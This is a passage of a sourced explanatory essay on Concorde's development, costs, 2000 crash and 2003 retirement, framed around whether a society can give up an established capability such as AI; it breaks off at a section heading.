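# Concorde's retirement in 2003 and what it shows about giving up a capability

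## What was Concorde, and why ask about its retirement?

Concorde was an airliner that flew faster than sound. British and French manufacturers developed it together in the 1960s and early 1970s, and British Airways and Air France carried paying passengers on it from January 1976 until 2003. It cruised at about Mach 2, or twice the speed of sound, which was around 1,350 miles per hour according to British Airways' *Concorde announcement* (2003). London to New York took about three and a half hours, compared with about seven on an ordinary jet. The Soviet Union also built a supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, but it carried passengers for only some months in 1977 and 1978, so Concorde is the only one that stayed in service for long.

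Most of Concorde's oddities followed from its speed. Kenneth Owen, a historian at the Science Museum in London, explains the trade-offs in *Concorde* (Owen, 2002), a volume of cabinet papers and recollections by the people involved. At Mach 2, friction with the air heated the skin to about 100°C and stretched the aircraft by some eight inches. Aluminium alloy could withstand that, but flying near Mach 3 would have required steel and titanium. Concorde weighed about 400,000 pounds at take-off, of which half was fuel and only 25,000 pounds, some six per cent, was payload. That was enough for about 100 passengers, with very little margin for flying further or carrying more.

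### The treaty and the bill

Governments started the project, and the airlines joined it reluctantly. In 1959 a British committee of officials and manufacturers recommended a supersonic airliner for the Atlantic. Ministers first looked for an American partner, then turned to France when they couldn't find one, and the two governments signed a treaty on 29 November 1962. Its seven short articles commit the two countries to share the work, spending and sales proceeds equally, but include no cost ceiling and no provision for either side to leave.

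Papers reprinted by Owen show that British ministers disagreed about the economic case. R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, reported that most of his committee did not believe the proposal could be justified by normal expectations of a return, though the ministers of defence and aviation rated its economics more highly. The arguments he listed in its favour were prestige, technical progress and the fear that staying out would mean giving up large airliners to the Americans. Britain was also trying to join the European Economic Community, and M. J. Michell, an official who later worked on the project, thought the wish to look like good Europeans had weighed heavily. The British Overseas Airways Corporation, the state airline that was expected to fly the aircraft and later became part of British Airways, told Butler's committee that on commercial grounds it would rather have made no commitment.

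The cabinet had an estimate of £150 million for development, give or take at least £20 million, to be split between the two countries. Figures for the final cost differ. Owen gives a total of over £1,700 million, of which British taxpayers bore about £880 million. The British government's figure for its own spending is higher, at £1,358 million gross, or £1,062 million after receipts, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament. Officials added up thirty years of accounts without adjusting for inflation, so the sum in modern money would be far larger. History of Government's *Concorde's first British test flight 50 years on* (2019) compares over £1.3 billion with an original estimate of £70 million. That estimate is close to Britain's half of the 1962 figure, so comparing it with the joint total would be unfair to the planners. British spending alone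 was still more than fifteen times the estimate, before allowing for inflation.

In October 1964 Britain's new Labour government announced that it wanted to re-examine the Concorde project, though it actually wanted to cancel it. Its lawyers warned that France might win compensation in the International Court, and by January 1965 ministers had promised to stand by the treaty with France. Eileen Denza, a Foreign Office lawyer, recalled that by 1974 the lawyers thought withdrawal was possible, and that the two governments carried on for reasons of politics and prestige.

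### How two airlines came to own the fleet

By 1967 sixteen airlines had reserved 74 delivery positions as a cheap hedge against a rival getting the aircraft first. Sir George Edwards, who ran the British manufacturer, called the reservations "phoney orders". Pan American and TWA dropped theirs at the end of January 1973, and other airlines followed within days, leaving only the British and French national carriers. In July 1974 the British and French leaders agreed to finish the sixteen production aircraft already under way and build no more. BAE Systems' *BAC Concorde* records that twenty aircraft were built, including two prototypes and two pre-production aircraft, and that fourteen entered airline service.

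The manufacturers never came close to recovering even their production costs. By the end of 1979 the British firms had spent £366 million on building aircraft, engines and spares and had taken in £146 million, according to Hansard (1980); the French firms had spent 3,386 million francs and taken in 1,552 million.

British Airways agreed to pay £164 million for five Concordes and Air France ordered four. The governments passed the five unsold aircraft to the two airlines for a token £1 or one franc, according to *Concorde History*, an online account. Each airline ended up with seven. In 1979 the British government also allowed British Airways to write off nearly all the cost of its aircraft, in return for 80 per cent of any future surplus from flying them.

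This still left the state paying for support, meaning the spares, testing and engineering advice that the manufacturers had to supply for as long as the type flew. In 1982 ministers asked British Airways to take over this cost, because the airline's own forecasts showed operating surpluses that would more than cover it up to 1988 (Hansard, 1982). They were prepared for a refusal, and that July a Treasury minister argued that further talks were pointless if the airline would not pay, according to declassified letters listed by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. Brian Walpole, who managed Concorde at British Airways, told the seminar in Owen's volume that the airline came within about a month of refusing, and that Air France might well have withdrawn too.

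Under the deal, British Airways took on the British share of support costs from 1 April 1984 (Hansard, 1984) and paid £16.5 million. According to the minister, this money bought the government's stock of spares and settled its share of the surpluses (Hansard, 1986), though people often describe it as the price of the fleet, as one of the airline's own managers did. Air France took over the equivalent costs from the French state in 1987.

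### Routes, fares and passengers

The plan had been a world network. British Airways began with flights from London to Bahrain, the first leg of a planned route to Australia, and Air France began with flights from Paris to Rio de Janeiro via Dakar. Flights to Washington began in May 1976 and to New York in November 1977, after a court case over noise. Air France also flew to Caracas and Mexico City, and British Airways shared a service to Singapore with Singapore Airlines.

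Little of this lasted. Concorde could not fly supersonically over populated land because of the sonic boom, the shock wave that people on the ground hear as a bang. Routes to Asia therefore needed long detours and the cooperation of governments along the way, and Malaysia's trade minister asked for more landing slots at Heathrow in exchange. There were also too few spare parts to stock a chain of distant airports. Air France stopped flying Concorde to Washington in 1982, and British Airways did the same in 1994. The only regular year-round services left were from London and Paris to New York, alongside seasonal flights to places such as Barbados and a healthy charter business that included supersonic lunches on Christmas Day.

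John McEnery, the civil servant in charge of Concorde from 1978 to 1981, thought that cutting the service back to New York made it viable. An airline normally has to keep an expensive aircraft in the air to pay for its purchase. Once the government had written off that cost, British Airways could leave Concordes on the ground and fly them only on routes where they filled.

Passengers paid for the time Concorde saved. An Air France return between Paris and New York cost $4,296 in 1986, about 17 per cent more than first class on a conventional aircraft, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Once the whitest of white elephants, Concorde is flying high*. The flight left Paris at 11 a.m. and landed in New York at 8:45 the same morning, so an executive had a full working day ahead. British Airways at first charged about 25 per cent more than first class. Jock Lowe, a Concorde captain and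 manager there, said the airline then asked its passengers what they thought they were paying. Most guessed too high, and the airline raised the fare to match. Many passengers plainly did not look at the price, presumably because their employers were paying it.

British Airways counted more than 2.5 million passengers on its Concordes over 27 years. That is about 93,000 a year, or somewhat more if we exclude the fifteen months the fleet was grounded after the 2000 crash. It works out to around 250 a day in both directions, fewer than one jumbo jet can carry. Airlines count journeys, and regulars flew repeatedly, so the number of different people must have been a good deal smaller. The 2.5 million may also be too high, since Owen, writing a few years earlier and apparently about both airlines, put the total at "over two million".

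### Whether it made money

The airlines said that Concorde made money from about 1983. Walpole told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that a British Airways Concorde broke even with 45 of its 100 seats taken, and that the average load factor, the share of seats filled, was 60 per cent, rising to 90 at times in summer and autumn. Cooper, in *Concorde is flying into the black*, reported in 1984 that the airline expected a profit of $25 million that year. Air France claimed an operating profit of 31.3 million francs in 1983 and 66.2 million in 1984, before the figure fell to 15 million.

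Those are all operating profits, meaning fares less the cost of flying. None of them subtracts the cost of development, and most also leave out the price of the aircraft. Nick Cunningham, a London airline analyst, doubted the British claim for this reason in The Seattle Times' *Concorde SST* (1994). The Independent made the same point by noting that the seven British aircraft averaged just over two hours of flying a day, when an airliner normally needs ten or twelve to earn a reasonable return. The two governments were also still paying for support during the first profitable years, Britain until 1984 and France until 1987.

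The airline's own people argued about Concorde's profit at the 1998 seminar that Owen edited. Gordon Davidson, who ran Concorde in the 1970s, had charged £16.4 million a year to its accounts for the cost of the aircraft. He said his successor "had a free aeroplane to all intents and purposes". Lowe objected that the support costs British Airways accepted in 1984 came, in the first year, to more than the depreciation it had escaped. Both can be right. From 1984 British Airways met Concorde's full running cost and still, by its own account, made a profit, so the profit should not be dismissed as an accounting trick, but taxpayers had largely bought the aircraft. Walpole also claimed that Concorde accounted for about a tenth of the airline's value when the government privatised it, but he could not restate the sum allowing for inflation when Edmund Dell, a former trade secretary, asked him to.

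In 1986 the minister said that operating revenue had made no direct contribution to Concorde's development costs. The state had received £7.2 million as its share of operating surpluses up to March 1984 (Hansard, 1984), less than 1% of Britain's net spending of £1,062 million. Divided among the 2.5 million passengers British Airways carried on Concorde, that spending comes to about £425 per journey, much of it in 1960s and 1970s pounds.

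At the end of the 1990s, nobody running the service expected it to stop soon. British Airways thought the airframes would last until 2006 and perhaps 2012. In 1998 Richard Beckett, Rolls-Royce's chief engineer for the engines, spoke of the aircraft flying for another twenty years, though Henri Perrier of the French manufacturer Aérospatiale doubted that it could fly much beyond 2010.

### Some terms, and the question

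Even if an airline has willing passengers and sound aircraft, each aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness to fly, which the authorities can suspend. Each type of aircraft must also have a type certificate holder, the company responsible for the approved design and for continuing technical support. For Concorde in 2003 this was Airbus, the successor to the original manufacturers. British Airways therefore depended on Airbus to keep its Concordes flying, even though it owned them.

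Withdrawal means taking a working technology out of use. A capability is something a society can do at a given time, in this case carry paying passengers faster than sound. Withdrawal does not always end the capability, because the owner may keep the means to start again. An equivalent replacement has to match the old technology on the feature people paid for. For Concorde that was speed, so a better seat on a slower aircraft does not qualify. Acceptance can mean that users switch without protest, that citizens at large tolerate the loss, or that a public body consents to it.

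A change is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost more than anyone will pay. Hysteresis, a related idea, means that the state of a thing depends on its history, so removing the cause of a change does not bring back what was there before. Suppose roadworks keep customers away from a village shop until it closes. By the time the roadworks end, the shopkeeper has sold the premises and the customers have got used to the supermarket, and the shop stays shut. Someone could still reopen it, so the closure is not strictly irreversible.

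Some people cite Concorde as evidence that a society can completely give up an established technology, and conclude that societies could also give up artificial intelligence (AI) and accept worse performance. The first claim is at least partly true, since Concorde service ended and, as of late 2026, nobody was selling tickets for supersonic flights. Whether Concorde supports the conclusion about AI depends on why the service ended, who decided to end it, and how much the people who lost it had relied on it.

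## What did the crash of July 2000 change?

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed just after take-off from Paris, killing 113 people. It was the only fatal accident in Concorde's 27 years of service, and many people date the aircraft's end from it. France's accident investigator, the Bureau Enquêtes-Accidents (BEA), reconstructed the flight almost second by second from the flight recorders, the wreckage and the debris on the runway, and published its findings in January 2002.

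### From a metal strip to a fire

The Concorde was flying a charter to New York with nine crew and 100 passengers, most of them German tourists. Five minutes before it took off, a Continental Airlines DC-10 had left from the same runway and dropped a strip of titanium alloy, about 43 centimetres long and 3 wide, from one of its engine covers. According to the BEA's *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse*, a workshop in Houston had fitted the strip sixteen days before the crash, and had neither made nor attached it as the manufacturer prescribed. The airport was inspecting its runways twice a day on average instead of the three times its rules required, but a third inspection would probably have missed a strip that had been there for only five minutes.

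In December 2010 a French court convicted Continental and one of its mechanics over the strip, and acquitted the mechanic's manager, two former Concorde engineers and a former French regulator. An appeal court overturned both convictions in November 2012 but left Continental liable for part of the compensation.

Concorde's crew planned to lift the nose at 198 knots (about 367 km/h). The aircraft was doing about 175 knots, already past the 150 knots beyond which a crew can no longer safely stop on the runway, when the front right tyre of its left landing gear ran over the strip. The strip cut the tyre, which burst and threw a 4.5-kilogram piece of rubber against the underside of fuel tank 5 in the left wing.

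The BEA's explanation is that the rubber dented the tank's skin inwards, probably without piercing it. Fuel hardly compresses, and the tank was nearly full, so the displaced fuel pushed outwards on the skin nearby, where the metal was only 1.2 millimetres thick. A panel about 32 centimetres square tore away. Investigators found it on the runway, bulging outwards and with no impact marks.

No one managed to reproduce the rupture. French engineers fired pieces of tyre at fluid-filled boxes, one built from a real Concorde tank panel, but their equipment could not reach the energy they thought the accident had involved. Their computer model did match the tests at lower energies. The British investigators, whose comments the BEA printed with its findings, noted that most of the tank's underside was missing. They thought a small, fast fragment might instead have pierced the tank and sent a pressure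 surge through the fuel, or that both had happened. Either way, a burst tyre had opened a large hole in a fuel tank.

The leaking fuel caught fire within about a second. The BEA left open whether a spark from damaged wiring in the landing gear bay or hot engine parts further back had lit it. The British investigators favoured the wiring. Tests on a full-scale rig had lit the fuel reliably with sparks near the landing gear. A flame starting at the engines would have had to travel forwards against an airflow of 90 metres per second, but kerosene flames spread at 6 metres per second at most.

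The two left engines then lost thrust. Engine 2, the inner one, took in hot gas from the fire and fell almost to idle. Engine 1 took in hot gas or debris, recovered, and lost thrust again as the aircraft left the ground. The captain had raised the nose 15 knots early, while the aircraft was drifting towards the edge of the runway. Trying to stop would not have saved those on board. The BEA's simulation showed the aircraft running off the runway at high speed, where the landing gear would have collapsed and the fire would probably have engulfed the aircraft.

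The crew shut down engine 2 after a fire alarm and tried to raise the landing gear, which would not retract. With the gear down and three engines working, Concorde needed 205 knots to hold its height. It flew for about a minute at around 200 knots and 200 feet. Then engine 1 failed, and the aircraft rolled steeply to the left and fell on a hotel at Gonesse. Everyone on board and four people on the ground died. The BEA concluded that the fire was damaging the wing so badly that the aircraft would have crashed even with all its engines running.

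Investigators also found mistakes at Air France. Technicians had left a spacer out of the left landing gear a week earlier, and the aircraft was about a tonne over its maximum take-off weight. The BEA judged that neither mistake had contributed to the crash. A retired Concorde pilot and a flight engineer argued that the missing spacer had slowed the aircraft, which would otherwise have been airborne before it reached the metal strip, but the flight recorder shows that the aircraft accelerated normally and ran straight until it hit the strip.

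### Earlier tyre failures

Tyres had been failing on Concorde since it entered service. Its wing had no flaps to add lift at low speed, so it took off much faster than an ordinary airliner, which put more strain on the tyres. The BEA counted 57 earlier bursts or deflations, 30 at Air France and 27 at British Airways. Objects on the ground caused 19 of them. Twelve of the 57 damaged the wings or tanks. In six of those twelve, something penetrated a tank, but it was a piece of tyre only once. None of the 57 ruptured a tank or started a fire.

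On average, a Concorde tyre failed once in every 1,500 flights. The rate fell to one in 3,000 between 1995 and 2000, but that was still about thirty times the BEA's figure for the Airbus A340, another long-haul aircraft, of about one in 100,000. The A340 figure comes from airlines' own incident reports and probably leaves out some failures.

The most serious earlier case was in June 1979, when two tyres failed on an Air France Concorde taking off from Washington. Debris, mostly from a wheel rim, punctured three tanks, which leaked 4 kilograms of fuel a second until the crew landed 24 minutes later. The manufacturer then studied the danger and concluded that it was greater than the authorities had assumed when they certified the aircraft. Concorde received stronger wheels and tyres, a system to warn of low tyre pressure, and an inspection before every take-off. After tests in 1980, the engineers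 decided that the underside of the wing did not need protection, because they expected any holes to be small and any leak too slow to feed a serious fire.

The improvements appear to have worked, as the BEA's counts of tyre failures during take-off suggest:

| Years | Flights | Tyre failures on take-off | Failures per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1981 | 24,052 | 13 | 5.4 |
| 1982–1994 | 42,628 | 8 | 1.9 |
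| 1995–2000 | 17,261 | 1 | 0.6 |

The BEA cautions that with so few events these figures give only a general idea. The figures also count how often tyres failed, which is weak evidence of how bad the worst failure could be. Learmount, Doyle and Moxon reported in *Flight International*, citing industry sources, that the original certification tests had not allowed for a single piece of tyre that heavy.

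The BEA thought that even a close study of every earlier incident would not have made the accident foreseeable, because nobody had seen a tank rupture in this way on a civil aircraft. But in November 1981 the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, had written to the BEA about four incidents on Air France Concordes and called them potentially catastrophic. The exact mechanism may have been unforeseeable, but the general danger of tyre debris near fuel tanks had been on record for almost nineteen years.

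In August 2000 the French and British investigators described the destruction of a tyre as "not an improbable event" on Concorde. They meant that it was likely to happen again. In July it had destroyed an aircraft in less than 90 seconds, and the crew had no means of judging the fire or putting it out. Airliners are acceptably safe only if failures that happen fairly often can't bring them down. Sir Malcolm Field, who chaired Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), said in The Christian Science Monitor's *'World's favorite airline' flys a little slower* that "a tire burst alone should never cause the loss of a public transport aircraft".

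Concorde had gone 24 years without a fatal accident despite this weakness mostly because it had made so few flights. By July 2000 the whole fleet had made about 84,000, while the Airbus A300 had made nearly 3.5 million. Concorde's clean record was weak evidence that it was safe. If its true risk had been one fatal crash in every 100,000 flights, the chance of getting through 84,000 flights without one would still have been about 43 per cent. If the risk had been ten times lower, the chance would have been 92 per cent.

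The crash in July 2000 raised Concorde's fatal accident rate from zero to about 12 per million flights. A single crash would have raised the A300's rate by about 0.3. Neither of Concorde's rates is a reliable measure of its risk. Its 57 tyre failures are better evidence, because there were enough of them to estimate a rate.

### Grounding and repairs

Air France stopped flying Concorde at once, on the orders of the French transport minister, Jean-Claude Gayssot. British Airways stopped too, but resumed the next day with the CAA's approval, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Concorde Redemption*. In The Independent's *Concorde grounding could last several months*, the CAA's Mike Bell defended that decision, saying the regulator needed a technical reason that applied to the whole fleet before it could ground Concorde. Three weeks later the CAA had such a reason, and British Airways, learning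 that the regulator was about to act, called a New York flight back from the runway at Heathrow, according to The Irish Times' *BA Concorde fleet grounded following notice of withdrawal of airworthiness certificate*.

On 16 August the investigators recommended that Britain and France suspend Concorde's certificates of airworthiness until the airlines and manufacturers had dealt with the risk from burst tyres, and the authorities agreed immediately. Aviation analysts told The Christian Science Monitor that this was only the third such case since the Second World War, after the Comet in the 1950s and a brief grounding of the DC-10.

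The BEA lists required changes that addressed each step of the accident. New Michelin tyres resisted damage better and would shed lighter pieces if they burst. Engineers also reshaped the water deflectors in front of the wheels, parts of which had punctured a tank in 1993, and removed a retaining cable that could become dangerous debris. They lined six of the thirteen fuel tanks with Kevlar and rubber, which would partly seal a hole and slow the leak if debris pierced a tank. To remove sources of ignition, engineers armoured the wiring in the landing gear bays, and crews had to cut power to the brake cooling fans during critical phases of flight, because the British investigators suspected the fans' cables of lighting the fire. Aircraft could no longer leave with the tyre-pressure warning system out of action. The authorities also banned the more volatile jet fuels and raised the minimum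 fuel for a second attempt at landing.

Lining the tanks was slow work. British Airways put about 150 engineering staff on the programme and chose volunteers to work inside the tanks, where they could stay only for a limited time, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news site. Weight was also a worry because the aircraft had so little margin. Mike Bannister, the airline's chief Concorde pilot, told Learmount that the linings added 150 kilograms and reduced fuel capacity by 350 to 400 kilograms. But the new tyres saved 160 kilograms and new cabin interiors another 350, so he called the net effect "neutral".

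While the work was under way, Geoff Thomas reported that all the modifications were expected to cost about £17 million ($24 million). According to Travel Weekly's *BA rethinks Concorde revamp* (2000), British Airways had also, before the crash, scheduled a £14 million cabin refit for early 2001, and it considered bringing this forward while the aircraft were grounded. This suggests that the airline did not expect its certificates to stay suspended.

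British Airways flew its first modified Concorde on 17 July 2001. On 5 September the British and French authorities issued the directives that allowed the certificates to be restored, and both airlines resumed passenger flights on 7 November. The grounding might have been shorter if British investigators had had better access to evidence. They complained that French judicial authorities, who were running a separate criminal inquiry, had let them see key evidence only briefly or late, and that this had significantly delayed safety measures.

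Jean-Louis Chatelain, an Air France captain who worked on the accident investigation and flew Concorde from 2001, told Thomas (2023), in *There Was No Market For Concorde*, that one aircraft from each airline soon ran over metal parts on the ground. He said the new tyres held through take-off and landing with the metal still stuck in them. He knew of no proof that the tank linings had made a difference, presumably because nothing had pierced a tank since.

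### Did the crash end Concorde?

Regulators grounded Concorde in August 2000, then named the defects, approved the repairs and let the aircraft fly again. Both airlines operated it until 2003, so safety rules did not force its retirement.

The crash grounded Concorde for fifteen months and lost the airlines some of their customers. In that time, regular passengers could get used to subsonic first class or to travelling less, and they might not return when the aircraft were recertified. This would be an example of hysteresis, since the old demand need not have returned once the cause of the grounding was gone. Flights also resumed only eight weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cut air travel across the Atlantic. Concorde would have met that slump even without the crash, but its customers would still have been in the habit of flying on it. Because the grounding and the slump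 overlapped, it is hard to separate their effects on demand.

The crash also interrupted plans to keep Concorde flying for much longer. Chatelain said that negotiations to extend the aircraft's life until 2017 were already under way before the accident, though he was speaking more than twenty years later and had not yet started flying Concorde when the talks took place. Other evidence makes some such plan believable. The BEA mentions that the authorities and manufacturers carried out a complete review of engine safety in 1998 with long-term operation in mind, and British Airways' estimates of airframe life at the time also ran beyond 2003. On the day of the suspension, Gayssot was still predicting that Concorde had "seven or eight years in front of it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Concorde Will Take Off Again, Officials Insist* (2000). That would have meant 2007 or 2008. The 2017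 date was probably the most hopeful one in discussion, but most of the dates were several years later than 2003.

In its investigation, the BEA also called Concorde "both an ageing and a complex aircraft" and found that its tyres, engines, hydraulics and emergency slides failed relatively more often than those of other airliners in service. Its engines shut down in flight at a much higher rate. Unreliable escape slides came up in every annual airworthiness review from 1994 to 1999, and the authorities raised the problem again in June 2001.

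The BEA pointed to Concorde's complexity and the era of its design, rather than wear, as the main reasons. The aircraft that crashed was nearly 25 years old but had flown only 11,989 hours, which is little for an airliner. The small fleet added to the difficulty because problems took longer to show up and to fix, and the French regulator had changed its project manager for Concorde five times in ten years. Materials were also running out, and the investigators could not build a fully accurate copy of tank 5 for their tests, partly because nobody made its aluminium alloy any more.

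The BEA recommended that the regulators, manufacturers and airlines put more resources into analysing Concorde's faults and correcting them quickly. It did not recommend retiring the aircraft. By then the two airlines had twelve usable Concordes over which to spread the cost, and in 2003 the forecast maintenance bill was one of the reasons for retiring them.

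## Why did flying Concorde stop paying by 2003?

British Airways and Air France both announced Concorde's retirement on 10 April 2003, seventeen months after it had returned to service, and gave similar reasons. British Airways said that passenger revenue was falling steadily while maintenance costs rose, and that talks with Airbus had confirmed the need for an "enhanced maintenance programme" that it could not justify. Air France (2003) described a growing gap between costs and receipts, and its chairman, Jean-Cyril Spinetta, said the service was making heavy, structural losses. Both airlines quoted Airbus president Noël Forgeard, who said that Concorde's maintenance needs were growing fast with age.

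The aircraft could have flown for several more years. *BA and Air France to ground Concorde* (Done, 2003) reported that the aircraft's engineering certification ran until at least 2009 or 2010, and that British Airways had earlier talked of extending it to between 2012 and 2015.

Neither airline had given a full breakdown of Concorde's costs and revenue, according to AFP's *High costs, environmental worries leave Concorde with no descendants* (2003), so outsiders could not check their figures. Lord Marshall, the chairman of British Airways, confirmed in Breaking Travel News' *British Airways Response to Virgin Concorde* that there had been no current statement of Concorde's results since its arrangement with the government ended in 1984. The evidence is therefore mostly figures that managers gave to reporters, plus a few that French ministers gave to parliament.

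### Fewer passengers on fewer flights

The French transport ministry gave the clearest figures in a reply to a member of parliament in August 2003. Air France filled just over 62 per cent of its Concorde seats in 1999 and 2000, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 20044*. The average fell to 50 per cent after Concorde returned to service, and in March 2003 it was below 30 per cent.

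Air France lost more passengers than the fall in load factors suggests, because it had also cut its New York service from seven return flights a week to five. On an aircraft with 100 seats, seven returns at 62 per cent carry about 870 passengers a week, and five returns at 50 per cent carry 500. Air France had therefore lost about two-fifths of its Concorde passengers before the bad months of early 2003. Spinetta told Flight International that loads had been about 50 per cent before the war in Iraq and 20 per cent since it began. He also said that Concorde had been profitable until the accident in 2000 but not since.

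British Airways did somewhat better, selling just under half its seats before the announcement, according to *BA chief blames French for killing off Concorde* (Webster, 2003). But it had cut its New York flights from two a day before the crash to one, so it was selling only about a quarter of the number of seats it used to offer. Rod Eddington, its chief executive at the time, recalled much later that only 20 people were on board on the day of the announcement, which was far from unusual according to *Concorde decision was the right one, says former BA boss* (Creedy, 2018). Fortune's *Goodbye, Concorde* (2003) also gave an average of 20 filled seats for the first few months of 2003, without separating the two airlines. That average is hard to reconcile with Webster's figure, or with a French average for March that was only somewhat below 30, so flights probably averaged 20 passengers only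 in the worst weeks.

Eddington said that major corporate customers, the bankers, lawyers and company bosses whose business had kept Concorde flying, used it 80 per cent less after it returned to service. The drop among all passengers must have been smaller. Walpole gave the average load in 1987 as 60 people. At two flights a day, that would be 120 passengers a day in each direction, and an 80 per cent fall would have left 24. British Airways was selling nearly twice that many seats, so many of its passengers were not major corporate customers.

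These customers were spending less on flying in general. Bannister told Flight International that take-up of premium fares was down 37 per cent, with Concorde "at the pinnacle of premium travel", but he did not say over what period or on which routes. Eddington told BBC radio, according to CBS News' *Au Revoir, Concorde*, that executives who were laying people off and telling staff to economise thought it inconsistent to be seen boarding Concorde. British Airways was itself cutting 13,000 jobs, 23 per cent of its workforce.

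Concorde was also easy to cut from a travel budget. A return ticket cost more than £6,000, according to CBS News. Arnold (2003), in *Why economists don't fly Concorde*, says it could easily cost £8,000, while a much more comfortable first-class seat on a jumbo jet cost about £3,000. In the 1980s, Concorde had cost about a fifth more than first class, at least on Air France. By 2003 a company could save up to £5,000 a trip by sending its executive first class instead.

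Ordinary aircraft still filled most of their seats during the slump. British Airways' turnover fell from £9,278 million in the year to March 2001 to £8,340 million a year later, according to its *Form 20-F* (2002), the airline's annual filing with the American regulator. Turnover fell again to £7,688 million in the year to March 2003, but the airline filled 71.9 per cent of its seats, slightly more than the year before, according to Breaking Travel News' *BA Reports Strong Cost Performance Delivers Full Year Profit* (2003). Air France's long-haul traffic grew by 4.4 per cent in the same year and its long-haul flights were 80 per cent full, according to its *Financial year April 2002-March 03* (2003).

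People were still crossing the Atlantic, but fewer of them paid the highest fares. In the winter of 2002–03 airlines offered very deep discounts on transatlantic routes while business traffic was well down, according to Aviation Strategy's *British Airways* (2003). A jumbo jet with several cabins could make up some of the loss by selling cheap seats. Concorde had a single cabin of 100 seats and very high running costs, so it could not do the same.

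Two other things may have kept passengers away, though nobody measured either. Eddington believed, but did not say publicly at the time, that some customers saw Concorde as a likely terrorist target after September 2001. The aircraft also sometimes failed to deliver the speed that people had paid for. Air France's Concordes made 590 flights in 2002, and eight of them, or one in 74, ended in a turn-back, a diversion or an abandoned take-off, the French transport minister told parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Question orale n° 258*, 2003). In February 2003 another Air France Concorde had to land at Halifax, Canada, after losing about 16 tonnes of fuel through a cracked fuel line, according to Learmount and Mackenzie. Air France told them that it had far fewer incidents than before the grounding, but that every small one now attracted press attention.

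### Why a small fleet costs so much

Air France said its maintenance costs rose by 72 per cent but did not publish the starting figure. Bannister said that part of the increase came from fitting mandatory new equipment to a small and unique fleet. His example was the armoured cockpit door, which airlines had to install after the attacks of September 2001. *L'arrêt des vols Concorde* (Duval, 2021), an Air France Concorde pilot's account of the final months, describes the new doors with their keypad locks. A door cost as little as $25,000 for a Boeing but $300,000 for a Concorde.

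Most of that difference probably came from design and approval work. Engineers have to design a door for each aircraft type, test it and get a regulator to approve it, and they have to do this once whether the type has twelve aircraft or several thousand. If the extra $275,000 per door was all for this work, the total for twelve Concordes was $3.3 million. Spread over a thousand Boeings, the same amount would add $3,300 to each door.

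The doors were a minor expense. Sources at Air France told Learmount and Mackenzie that terrain warning systems and other upgrades, which would soon be compulsory, would cost $40 million for the airline's four operational Concordes, or $10 million each. Spare parts for such a small fleet are also expensive, because the supplier has to recover the cost of tools and skilled staff from very few sales.

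Concorde also flew very little. Air France's five Concordes flew 1,812 hours in 2002, about an hour a day each, while British Airways' whole fleet averaged more than eight hours a day per aircraft in the year to March 2002. Low use had suited British Airways when an idle Concorde cost it little in capital. But engineers, hangars, calendar-based inspections and technical support from Airbus cost much the same however often the aircraft flew. When the airlines cut their timetables after 2001, they had to recover these costs from fewer flights. If one airline left, the other would also have to spread the cost of Airbus's support over fewer aircraft, and British Airways told Learmount and Mackenzie that the French withdrawal affected it in this way.

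### How large was the maintenance bill?

In early 2003 the two airlines and Airbus met to work out what Concorde would cost to maintain. Three accounts of the result have come out, and they conflict.

| Account | Sum | Period | What it may measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bannister, in Flight International, April 2003 | £40 million above the airlines' projections | "the next few years" | The gap between Airbus's forecast and the airlines' own, possibly for both fleets together |
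| Webster, May 2003 | £40 million on maintenance to keep Concorde flying | Two to five years | Probably the same £40 million, given as British Airways' bill |
| Eddington, quoted by Creedy, 2018 | £20 million on top of a programme of more than £50 million | Unclear | Perhaps the cost per year |

Bannister's and Webster's figures are probably the same number, which one reported as an overrun and the other as a total. Bannister is more likely to be right, because he ran the Concorde operation and said what the figure was compared with. £40 million over two years is £20 million a year, which would match Eddington's figure, but over five years it is only £8 million a year. Eddington was also speaking fifteen years after the event, and Creedy does not say whether the £50 million covered one year or several.

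For illustration, suppose that Eddington's sums are annual and cover British Airways alone. One return flight a day makes 730 flights a year.

| Annual maintenance | Per flight | Per passenger with 50 on board | Per passenger with 20 on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 million | £68,000 | £1,370 | £3,420 |
| £70 million | £96,000 | £1,920 | £4,800 |

A full return fare of £6,000 to £8,000 brought in £3,000 to £4,000 each way. At £70 million a year, maintenance alone would have taken about half to two-thirds of each passenger's fare with 50 people on board. With 20 on board, it would have cost more than the whole fare, before fuel and crew pay.

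The extra £20 million of maintenance comes to about £27,000 a flight, or the fares of seven to nine passengers. Walpole had said in 1987 that a British Airways Concorde broke even with 45 seats taken. The extra maintenance would raise that to between 52 and 54, and the airline was selling just under 50. Walpole's figure was sixteen years old by 2003, and the cut to one daily flight would have raised the break-even point further. Even so, a modest profit could have become a loss without any single change being very large. Arnold reports that people reckoned the New York service made British Airways an operating profit of £20 million a year. If that estimate was right, the extra maintenance would have wiped it out.

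If the £50 million and £70 million were totals for five years, maintenance would have risen only from about £14,000 to £19,000 a flight, or from £270 to £380 a passenger with 50 on board. Two more passengers a flight would have covered the increase, so the loss of customers would have to explain nearly all of the financial trouble. The published figures do not show which reading is correct.

Air France said that withdrawing Concorde would save it an operating loss of €30 million to €50 million a year, AFP reported. Spread over the 590 flights of 2002, that is €51,000 to €85,000 a flight. Fortune gave the one-way fare as $6,000, or around €5,500 at the time, so Air France would have needed roughly nine to fifteen more full-fare passengers on each flight to break even. A half-full aircraft would then have carried 59 to 65 passengers, about the load it had before the crash. The match is partly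 luck, since many passengers paid less than the full fare and the loss may be a forecast for a worse year than 2002. But the estimate agrees with Spinetta's account that Concorde made money before the accident and lost it afterwards.

Falling demand looks like the larger cause for both airlines. A flight that goes from 50 passengers to 20 loses 30 fares, while the highest estimate of the increase in maintenance costs is equal to nine fares per flight. The extra maintenance mattered because it ended the hope that a partial recovery in demand would be enough.

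### The write-off and the money already spent

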